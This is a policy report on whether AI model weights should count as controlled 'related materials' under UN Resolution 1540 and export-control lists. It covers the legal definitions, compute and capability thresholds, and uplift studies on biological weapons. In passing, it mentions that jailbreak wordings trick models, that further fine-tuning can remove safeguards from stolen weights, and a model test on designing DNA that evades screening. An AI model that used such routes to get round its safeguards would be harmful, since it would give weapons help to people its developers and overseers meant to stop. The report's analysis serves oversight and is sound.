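# Treating AI model weights as controlled items under security and export controls

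## What are model weights, and what does Resolution 1540 require?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. The developer stores them in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run and alter the model. If a model could materially help someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, the file itself becomes a security concern. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) already obliges every state to keep track of the physical ingredients of such weapons, guard them and regulate their export. Applying the same controls to weights would mean treating a file roughly as states now treat a vial of anthrax or a part for a uranium centrifuge.

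The United States has twice tried something close to this under its own export law. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 imposed a worldwide licensing requirement on certain privately held weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. In June 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could receive two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

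### How training produces the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected units that each do a simple calculation. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, then adds up the results and another learned number, the bias. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's are the weights, b is the bias and f is a fixed function. The term "model weights" usually includes the biases, as it does in a study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting model weights from theft.

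At the start of training, the weights are close to random. The developer's software feeds the network a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI capabilities and risks, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on narrower material and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody writes the weights by hand. What the model has learned about toxins, for example, is spread across a great many of them, and an inspector could not find it by reading the file.

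The file is large by everyday standards but manageable. RAND put the leading models of 2024 in the terabyte range. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The file is valuable because it costs far more to produce than to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Someone who obtains the weights avoids paying for the chips, data and research that went into them. According to RAND, they then need only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of layers and units into which the numbers fit. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an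 outsider may be able to infer it from the structure of the file.

### Why holding the file differs from using a service

Most people who use a leading model never have access to its weights. They type a request, and the developer's computers run the model and send back an answer. The developer can therefore screen requests and answers with separate filters, keep logs, close an account, or correct a fault for every user at once.

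None of these controls apply to a person who holds the weights file. The filters and logs run on the developer's service and are not included in the file, so the holder can run the model without the developer seeing. The holder can also copy the file as often as storage allows, and can retrain the model. As the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, many safeguards are in the weights themselves because fine-tuning put them there, and more fine-tuning can remove them.

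Users can also abuse models offered as a service, by finding wordings that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that attackers still succeed at a high rate. But these tricks cause temporary lapses, on machines that the developer can monitor and patch. They do not give the user what *AI Security Priorities* calls a "fully unconstrained copy of the model". The case for controlling weights as items, separately from any rules about services, rests largely on this difference.

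### Open and closed weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. According to PBS, in *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*, Meta released both the weights of its LLaMA model and the code that runs them in February 2023. Many people called this "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, disagreed because Meta's licence restricted commercial reuse. Under the Initiative's definition, a fully open-source model also comes with information about its training data.

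The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels of openness. At the first level, the public cannot use the model at all. At the second, users reach it through an app, at the third through their own software, and at the fourth they may also fine-tune it on the developer's machines. The fifth level is the first at which the developer releases the weight file, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta with Llama 4. The last two levels add training data and code. The step from the fourth level to the fifth matters most for control, because until then the developer can still withdraw access.

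Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which deters casual users, but copies on other people's machines remain. Openness also has benefits. Researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars can study a strong model, speakers of small languages can adapt one, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models lead open ones by less than a year.

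### What the Security Council decided in 2004

By 2004, treaties already covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But they bound only the states that had joined them, and India, Israel and Pakistan had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaties also dealt mainly with the conduct of states, so they largely did not cover terrorist groups or the trading companies that sold to them.

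The Council filled this gap on 28 April 2004 by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. Decisions under Chapter VII bind every UN member and override its other treaty obligations, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) explain in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing for the London institute Chatham House. The Council normally uses this power against a particular country or conflict. It had set general rules for all countries only once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. India objected that a body of fifteen members was acting as a legislature, and trying to extend the resolution to AI would probably revive that objection.

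The resolution places three main obligations on states. They must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons. Under operative paragraph 3, they must also set up domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". Means of delivery are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry such weapons.

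Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so a model that could help only with fraud or with attacks on computer networks would fall outside it, however dangerous the model was. But the resolution is not limited to terrorists. It defines a non-state actor as any person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read this as broad enough to include ordinary companies. They add that the controls in paragraph 3 apply to industry and to states' own holdings. Private companies train most of the leading AI models, so the application to industry would matter a great deal.

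### The four duties of paragraph 3

Paragraph 3 contains four duties, lettered (a) to (d). Each calls for "appropriate" and "effective" measures, and the Council left it largely to each state to decide what those words mean.

**(a) Account for and secure.** States must account for sensitive items and secure them "in production, use, storage or transport". For example, a public-health laboratory that keeps anthrax cultures records every vial, who took it out, how much they used and when they destroyed the rest, and someone periodically checks the freezer against the record. The laboratory also secures the vials, partly through background checks on the staff who may handle them.

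**(b) Physical protection.** This duty covers barriers and guards. For the same laboratory, it means a locked freezer in a restricted room, an alarm, and guards who respond to it. It overlaps with the duty to secure, and the UN journal 1540 Compass (2024) treats the two together as safeguards throughout an item's life.

**(c) Border controls and law enforcement.** States must detect and stop illicit trafficking. For example, a customs officer might open a crate whose papers list pump parts and find thin-walled tubes of the kind used in uranium centrifuges. The duty also covers brokering, so the police may pursue a middleman who arranged the sale from a third country and never handled the tubes.

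**(d) Export and trans-shipment controls.** An honest manufacturer of the same tubes must ask its government for permission before selling them abroad. Officials look at the buyer and the stated use, and they may refuse. States must also control goods that pass through their territory or change ships in their ports, goods that a first buyer resells to another country, and the financing and transport behind the trade. They must enforce these controls with criminal or civil penalties.

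*All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)*, a guide from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), describes the purpose of these provisions as securing an item from production to end user so that nobody can divert it along the way. Its checklist for full implementation includes "intangible technology transfers", meaning know-how that crosses a border by email or download, so export officials have had to think about files for some time.

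### Related materials, control lists and licences

All of this applies only to "related materials", which the Council defined in a footnote. To count, an item must be among the "materials, equipment and technology covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or be "included on national control lists". It must also be one "which could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the three kinds of weapon or their means of delivery. Many items with peaceful uses qualify, because the definition covers what an item could be used for. Whether model weights qualify depends largely on the lists.

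A control list is an official list of items that nobody may export without permission. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, groups civilian goods with military uses into numbered categories, including nuclear materials, electronics and computers. An export licence grants the permission. It normally names the item, the recipient and the purpose, and it may carry conditions. Many systems also have a catch-all clause, which requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for a weapon.

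No single control list binds all states. Groups of supplier states agree on common lists, among them the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, for chemical and biological items, the Australia Group. Pakistan insisted during the negotiations that such lists could not bind countries outside those groups. The Council "calls upon" states to develop national lists where necessary, which is weaker than the "decides" that introduces paragraph 3. The United Nations confirms in *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* that the committee overseeing the resolution neither endorses nor requires any particular list. A state could therefore add model weights to its own list without obliging other states to do the same.

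That committee has few means of pressing the neighbour. It does not investigate or prosecute, and the resolution does not authorise force. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) says that 185 states had submitted a first report on their measures by March 2026, but submitting a report does not prove that a state's controls work. Some states are still setting up basic controls. Kenya's *Strategic Goods Control Bill* (2026), published that month, would create a national control list, a licensing system and a committee to run them. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office, reports that the 1540 committee issued its first technical guide to export controls, which is voluntary, only in the past year or so. The next full review of the resolution is due by December 2027 and is an obvious occasion for states to raise the subject of AI.

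Resolution 1540's drafters designed it around physical objects. If someone steals a centrifuge tube, it is missing from the shelf. A pathogen culture fits the scheme less well, since a drop is enough to grow more. Model weights are files, so someone can copy them, leave the original in place, and send the copy abroad without going through customs. This raises the question of which of the resolution's four duties make sense for a file.

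## Do model weights already count as "related materials"?

The resolution's four duties apply to a weights file only if the file counts as "related materials", and for almost every state it probably does not at present. A weapons-capable model could help someone make a weapon, but no treaty, supplier group's list or current national list is known to include model weights, and the general wording of the existing lists fits them badly. A state could change this for itself fairly quickly, but changing it for every state would be much harder.

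The UN Security Council's definition amounts to three tests: whether the item is a material, equipment or technology; whether a relevant treaty, arrangement or national list covers it; and whether it "could be used" for one of the weapons or its means of delivery.

The last test is the easiest to meet, since a chemistry textbook or a kitchen blender could pass it, and any weapons-capable model does. What counts as "related materials" therefore depends mostly on the other two tests, and weights have trouble meeting either.

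### Software, technology or neither

The resolution does not define "technology" or mention software. In ordinary speech an AI model is technology, but export officials use the word more narrowly and draw up their control lists on that basis.

The UK government's December 2025 list is a convenient guide to that usage. It combines entries from several supplier groups and marks each entry's origin with a letter code. The main groups here are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. All three define technology and software in nearly the same words, and the UK definitions follow them closely.

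These lists define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, either directly or after conversion. A weights file is a long table of numbers that a separate program reads and multiplies, and it contains no instructions. That program is software, but the weights look more like data. The weights do determine what the program does, just as instructions would, which could be a reason to count them as software. But the figures in a spreadsheet also determine its result, and few people would call them a program.

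Technology means "specific information necessary for" the development, production or use of goods. It can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, algorithms, tables and "models". Here "models" almost certainly refers to engineering models, because it is listed alongside blueprints and engineering designs. Model weights are closer to "tables". The United States classified weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed them under ECCN 4E091, in category 4 (computers) and group E (technology).

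The harder question is what the information is for. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the UN journal 1540 Compass, proliferation researcher Hyuk Kim (2024) points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls only information required for items on its list. He compares AI to a field of study and concludes that it is generally not a controlled item on its own, but comes under control when someone applies it to an item that is. In his example, an engineer who knows how to detect anomalies in data writes software that finds faults in machines that produce a controlled material. Civilian factories use the same techniques, but this use would concern an export official.

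The weights of a general-purpose model have no such link to a particular item. The model can answer questions about centrifuges because its training data covered many subjects, including physics and engineering.

### What the word "required" leaves out

The General Technology Note, which covers most of the UK list, adds a second condition. Technology for listed goods needs a licence only if it is "required" for their development, production or use. The list defines "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or extending the performance, characteristics or functions for which the goods are controlled.

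Suppose a list covers machine tools above a certain accuracy. The design of the bearing that gives a tool its accuracy is required technology, but instructions for painting the casing are not, even if the manufacturer could never sell the tool unpainted.

This test is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, because the weights that hold its knowledge of toxins also help it write letters and correct code. Nobody can identify the portion that is peculiarly responsible for the toxin, and a developer could not remove it and export the rest.

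However, versatility alone does not exempt technology from control. The same definition allows different goods to share required technology, and technology required for controlled goods stays controlled even when it also applies to uncontrolled ones. The bearing design, for example, stays controlled even if a clockmaker could use it too. A government lawyer might therefore argue that a model which supplies the missing step in producing a listed toxin is required technology for that toxin, whatever else it can do. The lawyer would still have to show that the model was necessary, even though its knowledge came largely from scientific papers that a skilled person could read. That case seems weak for a general-purpose model but would be much stronger for a narrow one, such as a model fine-tuned on confidential designs for centrifuge rotors.

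The rules for nuclear items may be slightly looser, because the UK list attaches its definition of "required" to the general note, not the separate nuclear one, but the information must still be specific and necessary. Both notes exempt information in the public domain, which matters for open-weight models.

A state that wants to control general-purpose weights would do better to write a new entry that names them. The United States added a similar entry in January 2020 for software that analyses satellite and aerial images. One of its criteria was the use of a deep convolutional neural network, a standard technique for recognising objects in pictures. According to Kim, companies including ride-hailing services objected that this criterion described a common technique and did not set a usable limit. An entry for weights would face the same objection if it described how models work instead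 of what they can do or how much computing was used to train them.

### Does one state's list bind the others?

The existing treaties don't cover model weights, since they deal with weapons, pathogens, toxic chemicals and nuclear material. Weights could therefore count only through the arrangements or the national lists. The resolution refers to items "included on national control lists", in the plural, without specifying whose list counts.

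On a broad reading, an entry on any one state's list makes the item a related material everywhere. This reading has some logic, because the Council wanted to close gaps between countries, and smugglers look for those gaps. The other half of the definition, which covers treaties and arrangements, may already work this way, because the United Nations explains that every state must meet the resolution's obligations whether or not it has joined them.

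On a narrow reading, each state's duty follows its own list. The WTO, which administers world trade rules, says each UN member may adopt the lists it considers appropriate. That freedom is hard to reconcile with a rule that would let the United States or North Korea add to the legal duties of 192 other governments by amending its own list. Since the Council only "calls upon" states to develop lists of their own, it would be strange if it had bound them to everyone else's.

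The narrow reading is stronger, and practice supports it. ECCN 4E091 stayed on the US list from January 2025 until its formal rescission in November 2026, although BIS never enforced it. If the broad reading were right, every UN member would have had a duty during those 22 months to account for, guard and license the weights the entry described. There is no sign that any other government thought so. The case that the June 2026 directive binds other countries is even weaker, because it was a letter to one company, not a list entry.

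But the narrow reading lets a state avoid a binding duty by leaving an item off its list. The requirement for "appropriate" and "effective" controls limits this only loosely. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that countries differ over what is appropriate, although sharing model laws has brought their views closer together. If thirty or forty states listed weights, the others would find it harder to defend leaving them out.

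Some duties apply even without a list. Paragraph 2 of the resolution bans non-state actors from making weapons, and the ban extends to assisting them. A state should therefore be able to prosecute someone who knowingly gives a model to a group that is trying to make nerve agent. But paragraph 2 does not require the developer to guard the model beforehand.

### Three routes to a clear duty

Governments could settle the matter by listing weights nationally, by adding them to the arrangements' common lists, or by returning to the Security Council.

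| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National listing | One government | People and companies under its jurisdiction | Weeks to months |
| New entry in an arrangement | Every participating state | Members, through their national laws; arguably all states, through Resolution 1540 | A year or more |
| New Council resolution | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto | All UN members | Months to adopt, years to carry out |

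**National listing** is the fastest route. The US listed image-analysis software through an interim rule in January 2020, and companies were still submitting comments on it in March. The UK government could add weights to the national dual-use schedule it keeps alongside the entries it takes from the arrangements. US and Chinese lists could together cover most of the leading models, because companies in those two countries train them. The lists would do nothing about a copy that had already reached a third country, unless that country also acted.

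A state may not need to list model weights to control them. The bill before Kenya's National Assembly provides for controls on unlisted items, software or technology where there are concerns about weapons of mass destruction. Such a catch-all power could cover a weights file, although the file would still not be a "related material" because it would not be on a list.

Adding an entry to an export control arrangement's list requires consensus among its members. Russia could therefore block an entry in the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, and China could block one in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Neither country belongs to the Australia Group, so it may be the easiest place to agree on controls for models that help with biological or chemical weapons.

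The arrangements are political commitments, and their entries take legal effect only when members copy them into national law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019), for example, brought the groups' 2018 list changes into EU law. Since "related materials" include items covered by "relevant" arrangements, a new entry for weights could also create a duty for all UN members without another Council vote. States outside the groups would probably dispute this, as Pakistan did in 2004. They could also question whether Wassenaar is relevant, given its focus on conventional arms, although UNICRI names Wassenaar's dual-use list as a possible source for national lists.

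Agreeing on the entry would not settle who should get a license. Kim explains that export officials normally weigh at least the item's potential use in weapons, its destination, the stated use and the end user. With AI, the destination is less informative because the recipient can work through a cloud service in another country. The stated use is also unreliable because the recipient can fine-tune the model for something else. Kim cites a study in which researchers adapted a daytime surveillance model to work at night by training it further on infrared images alone, without the original dataset.

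That leaves the end user, and governments disagree about who is dangerous beyond well-known terrorist groups. A refused licence may look like a judgement on the buyer's country. Kim worries that such controls would gradually turn Resolution 1540 from an instrument against non-state actors into one that states use against each other. This is a serious obstacle for any route that needs wide agreement, because the governments that expect refusals would have to consent to the rule.

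A new Council resolution could avoid the argument about "technology" by naming model weights in its own definition. The Council can also move faster than treaty negotiators, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst noted in 2004. President George W. Bush proposed what became Resolution 1540 to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the Council adopted it seven months later. The five permanent members spent months on the draft before they opened the debate to the ten elected members, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a history by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. During those months, the draft changed from an initiative mainly about counter-proliferation into a more focused code of conduct that all five could accept (Datan 2005, *Security Council Resolution 1540*).

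A text on AI would face at least as much bargaining. In September 2026 the Council prepared its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, which lacks the force of a Chapter VII resolution. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks over the statement's references to particular groups and its language on new technology. The United States, which led the effort in 2004, has since withdrawn its worldwide licensing rule for weights and might not want the Council to impose another.

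### Has the 1540 Committee taken up AI?

Diplomats have discussed AI in connection with the resolution for several years, but in general terms. In March 2023 the UAE Mission to the UN warned the Council that non-state actors could misuse AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and called on governments and technology companies to work together on safeguards. According to UNODA, Council members at the Committee's annual briefing in March 2026 spoke of rapid technological change and new routes to proliferation.

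UNODA describes more specific discussions at events outside the Committee's own meetings. AI was a central theme at an export control forum that Japan and the Philippines held in Manila in March 2026. In June, participants at a University of Warwick symposium considered how AI and intangible transfers affect the resolution. UNODA's support unit has also proposed an AI tool to help officials recognise controlled goods, which would use AI to enforce controls rather than place AI under them.

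The 1540 Committee's online log of publications, *What's New?*, has no 2025 entry that mentions AI. Neither the log nor UNODA's June 2026 newsletter records any Committee discussion of model weights.

The Committee is also poorly placed to start one. It had no chair when the Council held its March 2026 briefing, so the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president. In an interview with UNODA, the British mission's expert on the Committee recalled that members had rejected six drafts of the previous year's work programme. The 2026 programme passed with a single draft, partly because it left out subjects likely to cause disagreement, and model weights would very likely be such a subject.

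UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a different approach. At a Council debate in November 2026, he called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted states to build that cooperation through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel on AI.

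### How far states have carried out paragraph 3

Adding weights to the definition would achieve little in a state that does not yet control centrifuge parts. The most readily available figures on implementation measure paperwork. In addition to the 185 first reports, UNODA says 157 states had named an official contact by March 2026, and the Stimson Center counted 47 that had submitted a national plan for carrying out the resolution. Some of the contacts are unsure of their role. A survey cited by the Stimson Center reached contacts in 105 states and received 34 replies, many from officials who had difficulty with reporting.

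The Committee records each state's actual measures in a table called a matrix. UNICRI's guide to the matrix has 16 headings for border and export controls alone, from licensing and control lists to transit, brokering and financing. The Committee is updating these matrices for the 2027 review and invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026. Regional figures suggest that the results will be uneven. Six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have export control laws, according to UNODA. Liberia last submitted a national report in 2013.

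Outside help is also limited. According to the Stimson Center, the Committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, and the Committee has no structured way to tell states which of their risks matter most. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider writing technical guidance, and the guide to export controls took until September 2025. At that pace, guidance on weights would arrive long after the models it described were obsolete.

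### States with data centres but no developers

Most countries will never train a leading model, but many will host one. The duty to account for and secure an item covers use and storage, so it applies to host countries too. If a US developer runs its model from a data centre in another country, a working copy of the weights is on that country's territory. If the weights counted as a related material in that country, the host state would need to know the copy existed and make sure someone was guarding it.

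This would require cooperation from people the state may have little power over. The owner of the building may rent space to a cloud company, which rents computers to the developer, which encrypts its files, so the owner may not know what the machines contain. The state would probably have to put the duty on the developer or the cloud company by making registration a condition of running the model there. A data centre in one of the five ASEAN members without an export control law might have no licensing office to register with.

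Transit controls are even harder to apply to weights. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) interprets the resolution as requiring controls on transit and brokering. This is practical for crates, because a port receives a manifest and can hold a container. But a file crosses a country as millions of encrypted packets, possibly over several routes that the network chooses automatically, and neither the state nor the cable operator can tell whether those packets contain weights or a film. No state could comply if "effective" transit controls meant finding weights in passing traffic.

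Regulating the companies that know their customers would be more workable. The logistics group DHL told UNODA that it screens its shipments, customers and vendors against UN, US and EU sanctions lists. A cloud provider could similarly check who was renting enough computing power to run a large model, though it might not learn which model. Investigators could also enforce controls against brokers by following payments and messages, without inspecting traffic.

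Even on paper, this is a considerable burden for a small government. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions took part in Costa Rica's April 2026 workshop on its national plan for the existing duties. The word "appropriate" gives such states some room. A country with no developer and no large data centre could reasonably argue that it needs only a law against supplying covered weights to weapon-makers, a power to license such weights if they are ever found there, and an official to answer enquiries from other governments.

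## Which models' weights would be covered?

Developers need to be able to tell, before sending model weights abroad, whether a control-list entry covers them. Governments could define coverage by the computing power used to train a model, by what the model can do in tests, or by naming particular models. Training compute is fairly easy to measure but is a poor guide to weapons risk. Capability tests address the danger directly, but their results are often ambiguous. A list of names is clear but goes out of date with every new release. A workable rule would probably use compute to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which models go on the list.

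| Way to draw the line | What it catches | What it misses | Who can check it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large general-purpose models | Small specialised models and cheap modifications | The developer and, in part, the data-centre operator | The line needs frequent revision |
| Tested capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Experts with access to the model | Models outgrow the tests |
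| Named list | The models on it | Successors and models that officials have not examined | Anyone who can identify the file | Each release leaves a gap |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), rates it "Critical" for cyber capability and "High", one step lower, for biology and chemistry. Only the biology and chemistry rating would matter under Resolution 1540.

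### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Engineers usually estimate it with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the weights. During training, each weight is used in about two operations per token to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust it. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, so only those active parameters are counted.

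A threshold based on training compute could cover a language model but miss a genome model, which learns from DNA sequences instead of text, even though the genome model might be more useful to someone trying to alter a virus. US rules once used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training a hypothetical language model with 300 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens would take 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³), or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is just above that threshold. Training a hypothetical genome model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1/46 of the threshold.

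Lowering the compute threshold far enough to cover the genome model would also cover many harmless language models, and there is little agreement on where to set it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how AI rules treat computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, found four that specify compute limits, with thresholds for an outright ban ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest would ban the genome model, while the loosest would not ban it.

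Compute does have practical advantages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study for the state's governor, notes that established methods exist for measuring it, that a developer can estimate it before building the model, and that data-centre operators may be able to verify it. Training the language model above would take about 125 days on 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity. An operator who knows how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can therefore tell whether the customer's figure is plausible. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the three jurisdictions it examined all rely on self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

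A fixed line also becomes less accurate over time. According to the same study, the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years, and a line that only a few models cross today would soon cover ordinary ones. Developers also learn to achieve the same ability with less compute, so some dangerous models would fall below the line. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5, it reported that a model trained by Mythos 5 had outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller.

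Another option is a threshold that rises as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition may suit audits of leading companies, but it would be a poor basis for weapons controls. A model that can help someone produce a toxin in 2026 can still do so in 2029, when it is no longer near the frontier.

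Developers can also deliberately stay under a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* cites four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The last method leaves the weights unchanged, so no limit on training could cover it.

The California study concludes that compute works best as an inexpensive first filter. The filter would need a second, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for such models at 10²³ operations, which the genome model above would have exceeded.

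### What developers' tests have found

A capability threshold describes what a model would enable someone to do. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between helping novices with known threats (High) and helping experts with new ones (Critical).

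Companies have reported models close to the lower thresholds since mid-2025. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) write in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed between June and August that year that their models' biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts. These disclosures did not prove that a model could help someone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

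OpenAI's High rating for Astra is precautionary in the same way. The company ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with thresholds based on how well human experts did. Astra refuses some dangerous questions it may be able to answer, so OpenAI also calculated an adjusted score that counts refusals as successes.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
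| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, one of them only after the adjustment. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish well between strong models, and is considering retiring them.

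In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic similarly says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether the model reaches CB-1, and treats it as if it does. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. But on a test of designing DNA fragments that could evade screening by companies that make DNA to order, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

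Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It had reached the same conclusion, with less confidence, about Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June 2026 directive. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if run without its safeguards, as a thief might run it.

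### Do models help people do laboratory work?

Making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices with the practical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the web alone or the web and leading AI models with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

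Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

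Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on the whole sequence of tasks, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The study was small, with 10 people on the written tasks and 47 on the coding tasks. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests the novices were not getting all the help available.

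Together, the two studies suggest that the models of 2025 helped much more with knowledge and planning than with laboratory work. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial describes the same gap in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026). OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to carry out experiments successfully.

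Evidence on newer models is limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Its design still raises the question of which baseline a legal definition should use. A model might "materially help" compared with a web search but add nothing to models that people can already use. If the law used existing models as the baseline, each release would make the next model easier to exempt.

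Experts are a concern as well as novices. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The newest results also suggest that models save experts more time than before. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card on an exercise in which teams worked on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that matching the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

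### Thinner evidence on chemical and nuclear weapons

Much less is known about how much models help with chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers the potential harm greater, and it uses the results to set a single rating for both fields. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Ratings that vary this much would be a weak basis for a legal control.

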